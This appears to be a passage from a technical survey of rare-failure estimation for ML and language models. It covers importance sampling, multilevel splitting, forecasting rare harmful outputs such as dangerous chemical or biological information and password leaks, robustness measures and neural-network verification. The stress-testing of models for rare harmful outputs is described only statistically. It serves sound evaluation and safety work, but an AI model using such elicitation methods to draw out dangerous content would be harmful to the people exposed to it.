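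All the trials may also depend on a single training run. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, trained 36 combinations of model and data 59 times each, changing only the random seed. For one combination, about one run in five fell below the required accuracy, and several of those runs were near chance level. A million tests without a failure on one trained model therefore don't bound the failure rate of the next model trained by the same procedure. Fifty-nine is the smallest number of runs that, if all succeed, puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of failing runs below 5%.

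### Testing where failures are likely

*Importance sampling* draws more tests from the inputs that are likely to fail and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be an input's share of ordinary use and Q(x) its share of the test. If f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from M tests is

r ≈ (1/M) × the sum of f(x)·P(x)/Q(x) over the tested inputs.

If a type of input is 50 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, each failure on it counts as a fiftieth of a failure. Suppose 1% of inputs in ordinary use are of a hard type that fails once in 1,000 tries, and the rest never fail, so that r is one in 100,000. If half of 10,000 test inputs are hard, about five will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 5 × 0.02/10,000, which equals r. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 tests to produce five failures.

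Now suppose that the easy inputs also fail once in 100,000 tries, which nearly doubles r. The 5,000 easy tests will show none of these failures 95% of the time, and the estimate will then be about half the true rate. In most of the remaining cases, one easy test fails and is counted with a weight of 1.98, which makes the estimate about ten times too high. Over many repetitions of the test, the estimates would still average to the true rate, but the tester has only one of them.

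The tester therefore needs to know in advance roughly where the failures are. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) got this information from weaker versions of the same agent. One of their agents controlled a simulated human body and failed when the body fell over. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. The agent had fallen much more often early in training. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on those early falls to predict which starting positions were dangerous, then tested the finished agent mainly from those positions.

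The median number of episodes before the first failure dropped from 110,000 to 33 for the simulated body, and from 1,000 to 5 for a simulated car. The paper reports median savings factors of 3,100 and 198. These factors measure how quickly the search found a failure. They don't measure how accurately it estimated a rate, although the same predictor can supply Q(x) for an estimate. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in the same situations as its earlier versions. If training removed the old failures and introduced a new kind, the predictor would direct the tests away from the new kind.

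### Five nines on school mathematics

Kim and colleagues learn Q(x) from the tested model. They took templates for school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. The failures were highly concentrated. For gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the failures on one template occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81% of the failures on another template occurred when a certain area was 35. Their method starts with uniform sampling, raises the probability of values that appear in the failures, and repeats this for ten rounds. It also keeps drawing some tests uniformly so that no input's weight becomes enormous.

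In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer tests than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. In every other case, the reduction was at most about 17-fold, and for some combinations of model and template there was none. The best case also depended on how Kim and colleagues defined a failure. They asked each question several times and counted a failure only if the majority vote was wrong, which excludes occasional slips and leaves the questions the model consistently gets wrong. The 156-fold reduction came from votes of 16 answers each, and with four answers per vote, the reduction on the same template was only 6%. A user who asks once and acts on the answer can also encounter the slips that voting excludes.

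The estimates distinguished two models that were both more than 99.9% correct on a template. Their failure rates were 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary benchmark with a few hundred questions would not detect. But these rates are still 25 to 60 times the five-nines level. Where a model had no failures on a template, the method had nothing to guide its sampling, which stayed uniform. For those combinations, Kim and colleagues report the ordinary limit from a million tests without a failure, 0.00053% (the upper end of a 99% interval). The method therefore needs fewer tests than uniform sampling only once some failures have appeared.

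Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied even rarer failures, using models small enough to test by brute force. As a harmless stand-in for a failure, they used cases where the model's top choice for the next word was one particular word. They ran 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of input to find words with a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these words even once.

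Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but it has to find inputs that produce the word. If the search finds none, the estimate is likely to be zero, however common the word is. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that don't need such examples. One method splits the model's internal activity just before its output into two parts that are uncorrelated across ordinary inputs. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many of those would produce the word. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. The pairing is valid only if the parts are independent, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, which biases the estimate.

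### Approaching a failure in stages

*Multilevel splitting* breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to failure, such as the amount by which a wrong label's score exceeds the right one's. The tester draws, say, 1,000 random perturbations of an image and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. Copies of these, moved about at random but never allowed below the lowest score of the 100, make up the next 1,000. The tester repeats this until a stage reaches actual failures. The estimate is the product of the shares:

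p(x) = Pr(reach level 1) × Pr(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × Pr(fail, given the last level).

If the share is one in ten at each of six stages, multiplying the shares gives a probability of one in a million. This estimate takes a few thousand samples, plus the random moves between stages. A direct test would need three million trials without a failure just to establish that the probability is no higher.

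*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied this to neural networks, estimating the failure probability of one input at a time. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) extends the idea to a network's average failure probability over all the inputs it may receive, and argues that for random changes, knowing that failures are sufficiently improbable is usually enough.

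Splitting works badly when the score doesn't indicate that a failure is near. If a failure region is surrounded by inputs that the system handles with full confidence, the samples move towards other regions and the estimate omits this one. The random moves also have to spread the copies widely. Otherwise, thousands of samples end up as near-duplicates of a few, and information is lost just as it is with correlated perturbations.

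### Rare outputs from a single prompt

A failure can also be rare because the model's answers vary at random and a given prompt almost always gets a safe one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling for this case too. It creates a less safe version of the model, samples answers from that version and weights each answer by how probable it is under the original model.

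ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, is for models that developers have fine-tuned to make a failure rare. It compares the model before and after fine-tuning and exaggerates the difference in the opposite direction, until the failure is common enough to count. Let α be the size of this step, where α = 0 is the model before fine-tuning and α = −1 is the model after it. Over a certain range, the logarithm of the failure rate is close to a straight line in α. If the rate is P* at step α*, and the line has slope s there, then the estimate for the fine-tuned model is

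P(−1) ≈ P* · exp(−(α* + 1)s).

A single batch of answers supplies both P* and s. The failures in the batch give P*. The slope s is the average rate at which the log-probability of those failing answers changes with α, and it can be calculated from the two models' word probabilities. α* comes from a scan that takes little work and doesn't require anyone to judge answers.

In the main example, the model has to write a line of code that compares two secret values without leaking information through its running time. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison. Two thousand answers typically contain no failures, but at α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed.

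Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates against direct counts, with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. Each batch had 1,024 judged answers, and the scan added roughly 1,700 to 2,600 unjudged ones. A direct count at the lowest rates can take hundreds of thousands of answers.

These estimates can be far off. On one programming task, the exaggerated model failed in different ways from the fine-tuned one. Importance sampling from the same batch gave a rate about 77 times too low, because it can only reweight failures that occur in the batch. The straight-line estimate was within about a third of the true rate. But on another task the straight-line estimate was eight times too low, and for an earlier checkpoint of the model on the first task it was five times too high. A tester who doesn't know the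 true rate can't tell which case applies, though a large disagreement between the two estimates is a warning.

ALE has so far worked on one model, Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code. It requires full access to the model before and after fine-tuning, so an outside tester who can only send prompts can't use it. It estimates the failure probability only for the chosen prompts.

### Forecasting from near misses

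*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses how the risk of failure varies across prompts. A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. Even if none of the thousand causes a failure, some come closer than others, and the closest ones help predict failures among the larger number of requests.

Their measure of closeness is the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour when the model samples its answer at random. This is the per-input failure probability p(x). Collecting one answer per request shows only whether that answer failed, but a tester can estimate p(x) by collecting many. When the behaviour is a particular sentence, the tester can calculate p(x) exactly from the model's word probabilities, even if it is one in a billion.

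The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure p for each of m test requests.
2. Convert each p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests that score above each one: ln(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score there, ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, is the forecast for the riskiest of n requests.

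Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar extremes, explains the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of only three families of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level becomes a straight line far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues argue that language models should belong to this family, by analogy with the way a model's average error on validation data falls as training grows, but their main evidence is that the line fits the data.

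In terms of p, the line means that −ln p for the riskiest request shrinks by a fixed factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose one request in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast continues that pattern:

| Share of requests | Failure probability of at least | Source |
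|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |

A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing in this example.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The *worst-query risk* is the highest failure probability p among n requests, the *behaviour frequency* is the share of requests whose p exceeds a threshold, and the *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when each request gets one answer. The aggregate risk uses the same formula as the success rate at N tries, but with a separate p for each request. It can be high even when every p is low. If 90,000 requests each have a failure probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 59%.

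For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. The researchers measured the probability that a model would answer each request with one particular sentence containing the information. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests, then compared each forecast with the actual highest probability. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

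Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all sizes, 72% were that close. The method fits a line to the top ten scores, and its forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low in 72%.

With an error of a factor of ten, a true risk of 1% could be forecast as 0.1% or 10%. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average. The 34% of forecasts that were too low matter most for safety, because a developer relying on them would think a model is safer than it is. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so this one tends to overestimate risk. But it doesn't come with a 95% limit like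 the one for a clean test, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

Other forecasts were more accurate. Forecasts of the behaviour frequency were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The error in the worst-query risk fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether some request would succeed more than half the time. These probabilities were higher to begin with, so the forecasts did not have to extrapolate as far.

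The longest forecasts were for about 1,000 times as many requests as the test they started from, because checking a forecast requires measuring the larger set too. A forecast from a thousand requests to a billion would be for a million times as many, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

### Kinds of input that the test does not contain

The main objection to the forecast is that its ten highest scores come only from the kinds of request in the test. If a dangerous kind is missing, extending the line can't reveal it. Suppose one request in 10,000 is written in a language in which the model's safety training works badly. A test of 900 requests has a 91% chance of containing no such request, while 90,000 requests in deployment would contain about nine. By the 3/n rule, a kind of request that never appears among the 900 could still make up 0.33% of use, or about 300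 requests in 90,000.

This can happen even when the test and the deployment draw from the same distribution, as Jones and colleagues assume. If users change their behaviour after release, or attackers adapt to the model, the test may lack a kind of request that later becomes common.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out how much each source of error contributes. For the riskiest request in deployment,

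forecast − actual score ≈ T + C − G.

T is noise from random variation in the top test scores, and its distribution is the same for every model apart from a scale factor. With ten scores, T makes the forecast too high on average. C comes from any bend in the true tail and can be positive or negative. G is zero unless deployment contains a risky kind of input that the test lacks, in which case it is positive and makes the forecast too low.

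They also looked for the problem in prompts from real conversations that someone had marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. The 34% from Jones and colleagues therefore shouldn't be treated as a general rate of underestimation. Jones and colleagues generated all the requests for each topic by giving one instruction to one model, so a rare kind of request was less likely to turn up than it is among real users.

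No forecasting method can predict scores that are unrelated to anything in the test, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small set that represents the test and a large set that represents deployment. They make a forecast from the small set and train the model to reduce the forecast's error on the large one. They want the model's rare failures to continue the pattern of its near misses.

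A model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous, for instance by failing more often on the inputs in the small test. In one trial without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. To prevent this, the main version of the method uses an input's score to change the model only when the change would lower that score.

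The researchers tested this version on two artificial tasks. In the first, a language model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were of a particularly dangerous kind, so a test of 44 prompts would contain none of them about 87% of the time. Training this way reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with a factor below 6 for simply training the model to leak less. In the second task, an agent had to cross a grid with rare traps. There, the error fell by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from simply training the agent to do well. The worst failures also became less severe in both tasks.

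Results on real toxic prompts were weaker. The first attempts ruined the models' answers. A version designed to change the models as little as possible left the answers normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, with improvements in 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

The method still requires someone to score a deployment-sized set of inputs that includes the rare kinds, but for training instead of evaluation. A developer who has such a set could also search it directly for failures. Schwarzer and Niekum tested their models on new passwords, grids and prompts, but only of kinds present in training. The training is most useful to someone who will later need many forecasts from small tests and has reason to believe that no new kinds of input will appear.

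## Which measures lie between the average and the worst case?

The average failure rate and the worst-case failure rate both summarise the per-input failure probabilities p(x₁), …, p(xₙ). The average is their mean, and the worst-case rate is the fraction of them that are above zero. Several other measures fall between the two, and they can give different answers about which of two systems is more robust.

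The table shows these measures for case A, in which ten of 1,000 inputs fail on all 100 versions, and case B, in which every input fails on one of its 100 versions. All the entries are failure rates.

| Measure | Question it answers | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | How often does a random trial fail? | 1% | 1% |
| Share of inputs over a 5% tolerance | How many inputs fail on more than one random version in 20? | 1% | 0% |
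| Conditional value at risk, worst 1% of inputs | How often do the worst-affected inputs fail? | 100% | 1% |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% of each input's versions | How often would inputs fail if bad versions were up to 20 times as common? | 1% | 20% |
| Power measure, power 2 | No simple question | 1% | 10% |
| At least one failure in eight runs | How often does a task go wrong when repeated? | 1% | 8% |
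| Worst single version | Is there one change that breaks many inputs? | 1% | 1.1% to 100% |
| Worst-case failure rate | How many inputs have any failing version? | 1% | 100% |

### Allowing a small share of failures

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count an input as a failure only if it fails on more than a chosen share ρ of its random perturbations:

V(ρ) = the share of x₁, …, xₙ for which p(xᵢ) > ρ.

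They report 1 − V(ρ) as an accuracy and call the approach probabilistic robustness. With a finite list of versions, V(0) is the worst-case failure rate. Raising the tolerance never increases V. In case B, V is 100% for every tolerance below 1% and zero at 1% and above, so a result at a single tolerance can be misleading.

Plotting V(ρ) for every tolerance ρ avoids this problem. The left end of the curve is the worst-case rate, and the area under it is the average failure rate. In case A the curve stays at 1% across all tolerances, while in case B it stays at 100% up to a tolerance of 1% and then drops to zero, so the area is 1% in both cases.

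The average also limits how many inputs can be over the tolerance. Each of them contributes more than ρ to the sum of the failure probabilities, so V(ρ) can't exceed r/ρ. If the average failure rate is 1%, at most 20% of inputs can be over a 5% tolerance. A perfect score of V(5%) = 0 guarantees only that the average is no higher than 5%, so the system may still fail in one trial out of 20.

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It Begins with a Boundary*, point out a flaw in this definition. In their example, a classifier gets one of only two data points wrong because a thin spike of the wrong class reaches exactly that point. Nearly all perturbations of the point land outside the spike and get the right label, so the classifier still gets a perfect score. They propose counting an input as a failure if the system is wrong on the original *or* if p(x) exceeds ρ. If case B were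 reversed, so that every input failed only in its original version, the first definition would count 0% of inputs as failures at a 5% tolerance, and the corrected one would count 100%.

Such inputs seem to occur in practice. In Robey and colleagues' results, one classifier of house-number photographs is right on 80.7% of the originals but on 85.6% of randomly perturbed copies. So on average, at least a quarter of the copies of the misclassified photographs must have received the right label. The figures don't show how many of those photographs would pass a strict tolerance.

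The term "probabilistic robustness" can also describe a single input, as in the first section. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines it as the share of perturbations that leave the system's output unchanged. Under this definition, an input that always gets the same wrong label counts as perfectly robust.

### Testing whether an input is within the tolerance

A tester can't observe p(x) directly, so they use a hypothesis test to decide from a sample whether p(x) exceeds the tolerance ρ. They assume that it does and accept the input only if the sample would be improbable under that assumption. By the same reasoning as for the confidence limits in the previous section, 59 random versions of the input without a failure are enough for a 5% tolerance and a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the input.

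A *sequential* test needs fewer trials because it stops as soon as the evidence is clear. Suppose a tester wants to separate inputs that fail at most 1% of the time from inputs that fail at least 5% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way. A test of fixed size needs 181 versions of every input. Under the classic sequential rule, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester keeps a running score for each input. A failure adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61 to the score, and a success subtracts ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.041. The tester rejects the input if the score reaches +2.94 and passes it if the score reaches −2.94. An input that never fails passes after 72 versions, and one that always fails is rejected after two. Case A would take about 71,000 trials instead of 181,000.

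The 5% risk applies to each input separately. If 1,000 inputs all had a failure probability of 5%, about 50 would pass by luck.

Zhao describes a sequential test for programs that generate images from text. Because these programs produce a different picture each time, a single picture can't show whether changing a few characters of the prompt affected the output. The test compares a set of pictures made from the original prompt with a set made from the altered one, and stops early when the difference is clear.

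*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a measure for networks that predict numbers. It needs no access to the network's internals and gives an upper bound that the mean squared error under random perturbations of a given size should not exceed, with high probability. Because the bound applies to an average, it doesn't show whether the error on any particular input is within a tolerance.

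Results from different methods have been hard to compare. Zhao reviewed 15 papers on estimating probabilistic robustness, most of them about image classification, and found no common benchmark. *PRBench* (2025) has since proposed one.

### Averaging over the worst part

Conditional value at risk comes from finance, where it means the average loss in the worst share of outcomes. A tester can apply it to inputs by sorting them by failure probability and averaging over the worst share q:

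T(q) = the mean of the qn largest values among p(x₁), …, p(xₙ).

For the worst 1% of inputs, T is 100% in case A and 1% in case B. The worst-case failure rate is 1% in case A and 100% in case B. The rankings are opposite but both valid, because T measures how often the system fails on its worst inputs, which always fail in case A, while the worst-case rate is the share of inputs that can fail, which is all of them in case B. A hospital whose scanner produces images like the ten bad ones would care about T.

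T is also the highest average failure rate that could result from a change in the operational profile (the mix of inputs), provided no input becomes more than 1/q times as common as in the test. For q = 1% in case A, the profile that produces this rate consists entirely of the ten bad inputs.

Robey and colleagues take the worst share over the perturbations of each input instead, and then average over the inputs. Bungert and colleagues show that when every trial simply passes or fails, the value for one input is

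min(p(x)/q, 1).

With q = 5%, this gives 1% in case A and 0.01/0.05 = 20% in case B, so the two cases rank in the same order as under the worst-case rate. As q falls from 100% to 1%, the value for case B rises from the average failure rate, 1%, to the worst-case rate, 100%. The same name is therefore used for two measures that rank the cases in opposite orders, and a report has to say whether the "worst 5%" refers to inputs or to perturbations.

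Robey and colleagues chose conditional value at risk mainly for training. A count of inputs over a threshold doesn't show which way to adjust the network, because a slight improvement usually leaves the count unchanged. Conditional value at risk falls gradually as the network improves, and it is never lower than the loss the threshold measure would give.

### Raising the loss to a power

Leslie Rice and co-authors proposed another route from the average to the worst case in 2021, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*. As Robey and colleagues describe it, the measure raises the loss on each perturbation to a power s, averages over the perturbations, takes the s-th root and then averages over the inputs. High powers give the largest losses more influence. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the result for one input is

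p(x)^(1/s).

In case A, the average is 1% for every power s. In case B, it rises from 1% at s = 1 to 10% at s = 2, 63% at s = 10 and 95% at s = 100, and it approaches the worst-case rate as s grows.

When perturbations vary continuously, the limit as the power increases can be slightly lower than the true worst case. An isolated failing point has zero probability under random sampling, so it doesn't affect the measure at any power.

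Robey and colleagues object that the measure takes a lot of computation during training and that nobody can say what a given power means for robustness. The second objection seems right to me only for pass-or-fail results such as case B, where 10% is not the share of anything.

### Succeeding on every run

Agents are often scored by pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k runs. If the runs of a task are independent, then

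pass^k = the mean of (1 − p(x))^k over all tasks.

One minus pass^k is also the formula for an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in k random tries, although here the tries are ordinary runs rather than attacks. If each run draws one of the 100 versions at random, pass^8 is 99% in case A and 92% in case B.

The similarly named pass@k is the chance that *at least one* of k runs succeeds. An agent that completes each task 80% of the time has a pass@5 of over 99.9% and a pass^5 of 33%. Pass@k is relevant when someone can check the results and keep a good one, as with code that has to pass a test. Pass^k is relevant when every run has consequences, as with payments, where a later success doesn't make up for an earlier failure. Xu distinguishes read-only queries from actions such as payments and software deployments, which can be impossible to undo.

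If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^k for k = 3 is 40%, because four of the ten ways to pick three of those runs contain no failure. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the third power gives 51%, and with few runs this method tends to overestimate pass^k.

### The worst named condition

A tester can also calculate the average failure rate separately for each named condition, such as fog or a stuck sensor, and report the highest. In case B, the worst version has the 1.1% rate from the first section if the failures are spread evenly, but 100% if all the inputs fail on the same version. The measure therefore reveals failures with a shared cause but can miss scattered ones.

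Windmann and colleagues used it to test forecasting models with eight kinds of sensor fault. For each fault, they divided the model's squared error by its error on clean data, so a score of 2 means that the fault doubled the error. These are the scores of four models on road traffic data from 862 sensors near San Francisco:

| Model | Mean of eight faults | Worst fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.293 | 1.911 |
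| PatchTST | 1.296 | 1.676 |
| DLinear | 1.081 | 1.177 |
| GRU | 1.071 | 1.284 |

Chronos-2 and PatchTST have almost the same mean, but the worst fault nearly doubles Chronos-2's error and raises PatchTST's by about two thirds. Of the seven models tested, GRU has the best mean and DLinear has the best worst-fault score. On the other three datasets, the same model comes first on both measures.

Windmann and colleagues prefer the worst fault because they don't know how often each fault occurs in use. A plain mean would give all eight faults equal weight, as if they were equally common. Their score is still partly an average, since each fault's result covers severities from mild to strong.

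A worst-condition score can also change a lot between training runs. Three rounds of training and tuning PatchTST on air-quality data from Beijing produced almost the same error on clean data, but worst-fault scores of 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. The second version was unusually sensitive to brief spikes in the readings, but its error on clean data gave no reason to reject it.

Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) found a bigger contrast in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*. Virtual sensing means estimating something that is hard to measure from other sensors' readings. One task was to estimate a car's tyre temperature from 11 signals. They applied ten kinds of fault to one signal at a time, at 20 levels of severity, for 2,200 combinations. The error of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, rose by only 19% on average. Yet even at the lowest severity, at least one fault made it no better than always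 guessing the average temperature in the training data.

However, even a fault at the lowest severity can be large. When a sensor is stuck, severity determines the value it is stuck at, and the model loses all the information from that sensor even at the lowest level. Readers need to know which fault produced the worst result before they conclude that a tiny disturbance caused it.

A score that depends on one combination out of 2,200 is also noisy. Brandt and colleagues found statistically significant differences between models on both average measures, but not on the severity at which a model first became useless (p = 0.187). Chance also makes the worst of several conditions look worse than it is, as it does with the worst of several wordings. If a system fails 5% of the time under each of eight conditions and the tester runs 100 trials per condition, the highest measured rate will be about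 8% on average.

### Do perturbations that almost never occur matter?

Zhao argues that where nobody is attacking a system, it is enough to keep the share of failing perturbations below an acceptable level, and that requiring zero is often unnecessary. Robey and colleagues add that requiring zero has a price, because a few very rare perturbations can force a classifier to give up accuracy on ordinary inputs. Their results for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, show both the price and what it buys. The table gives failure rates for three ways of training:

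| Training | Originals | Random changes, average | Over a 1% tolerance | After a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6% | 9% | 21% | 99% |
| Adversarial | 16% | 16% | 18% | 53% |
| With a tolerance | 6% | 6% | 11% | 99% |

Adversarial training nearly triples the errors on original images. Training with a tolerance avoids this increase and halves the share of images over the 1% tolerance, compared with ordinary training. But it doesn't protect against a search for failures, which finds one for 99% of the images.

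Tolerating a small fraction of failures sacrifices little accuracy because random perturbations in high dimensions rarely move an input far in any given direction. Suppose perturbations are drawn evenly from a ball of radius ε in 3,072 dimensions. Only 1% of them move the input more than 0.042ε in a given direction. A flat boundary at that distance therefore satisfies a 1% tolerance, whereas ruling out every failure requires a boundary 24 times as far away. Even a tolerance of one in a million requires a distance of only 0.086ε. In a simple model with two Gaussian clusters, Robey and colleagues prove that the accuracy lost by meeting any fixed tolerance above zero approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows, while the loss for a tolerance of exactly zero does not.

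The result also depends on how the tester draws the perturbations. In case B, every version has a 1% chance of being drawn, and no input exceeds the 5% tolerance. If the failing versions made up 10% of what the system receives in use, every input would exceed the tolerance. Real disturbances, such as a dirty lens, are rarely spread evenly over a perturbation set, so a tester who samples evenly may measure a risk that no user faces.

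*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for cases where the distribution of perturbations is unknown. How conservative such an estimate is depends on which distributions it allows. If it allows all of them, including one that always draws the failing version, it becomes the worst-case failure rate. Conditional value at risk over perturbations is a compromise. With q = 5%, it allows every distribution that makes no version more than 20 times as common as in the test.

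An attacker can exceed any such limit by choosing the failing version every time. In case B, an attacker who can find the failing version of each input succeeds on all 1,000, even though every input is within the 5% tolerance. Protecting against such an attacker requires a tolerance of zero, and no amount of random sampling can show that an input meets it.

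## Can nearby failures be ruled out by proof?

Proof can rule out nearby failures if the set of perturbed inputs is defined exactly. Formal verification calculates limits on a network's output over the whole set without testing each input. Randomized smoothing replaces the network's answer with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and a clear enough majority guarantees that no small change can overturn the result. Both methods reduce accuracy and require extra computation, and both are hard to apply to rewordings.

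### Bounding a network's output

A verifier has to show that no input in the perturbation set leads to a failing output. The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network can take. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = 3 − h₁ − h₂.

The original input is (0, 0), each value may change by up to 1, and the answer is correct if y is above zero.

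1. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −2 and 2.
2. The hidden units replace negative values with zero, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2.
3. The output y is therefore at least 3 − 2 − 2 = −1.

Since the lower bound of −1 is below zero, it doesn't rule out nearby failures. There are none, though, because y equals 3 − |x₁ − x₂|, which never falls below 1 for these inputs. The third step allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 2, although one of them is always zero. Interval bounds ignore this kind of dependence between units, so they can fail to prove that a safe network is safe, but any proof they do give is valid.

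Splitting the problem into cases recovers the lost connection. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is zero, h₁ is at most 2 and y is at least 1. By symmetry, y is also at least 1 in the other case, and the two cases cover the whole perturbation set. A verifier can also halve the ranges of x₁ and x₂ to get four smaller boxes, and interval bounds show that y is at least 1 in each.

Enough splitting always settles the question for networks built from units like these. Once each unit is known to be either zero or positive, the network is linear and its lowest output is easy to calculate. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided units may require more than a billion cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is always fast. Designers of verifiers for large networks therefore usually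 accept that their tools will sometimes find no proof.

Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. When z lies between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is never above the line 1 + z/2. In the example, h₁ is at most 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 and h₂ is at most 1 + (x₂ − x₁)/2. The terms with x₁ and x₂ cancel when we add these limits, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 2 and y is at least 1, with no splitting. Some tools use *zonotopes* instead, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as a centre plus a list of directions in which a point may move by a limited amount. A zonotope keeps track of which units depend on the same directions. In deeper networks, the errors of these approximations build up from layer to layer, so the best tools also use splitting.

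Similar bounds can also give an upper limit on how often an input fails. Zhao describes PROVEN, a method that encloses a network's output between two linear functions and then uses a probability inequality to bound the effect of random perturbations.

### What current verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

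Verification works well for small control networks. The ACAS Xu networks use five input values to advise aircraft on which way to turn to avoid a collision. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, 139 with a proof. A deliberately simple entry that used straight-line bounds without splitting proved only 54. Another benchmark has 12 problems about control systems with two to six state variables. These problems cover every permitted state rather than the areas around a few test inputs. Three tools settled all 12, half with proofs and half with counterexamples.

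We can't conclude that verifiers would settle 94% of the problems developers care about, because the participants voted on which benchmarks to include and many of the networks are tiny. Two vision transformers, a type of network common in image recognition, had only two or three layers, about 70,000 parameters and an accuracy of around 60%. For these networks, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 problems with changes of up to 1/255 per colour value. It also proved all 18 problems for a network with 138 million parameters, but some of those allowed only one pixel to change. We therefore can't judge how hard a proof is from the number of parameters alone.

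Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. The competition penalised a tool for a wrong answer or for a counterexample that failed a check. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such results, and α,β-CROWN had one. ACT had ten. It also claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than the winner. Nobody contradicted those claims, but the benchmark was unlikely to expose false ones because its designers had removed most images with a known failure. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no penalties, although its developers had produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

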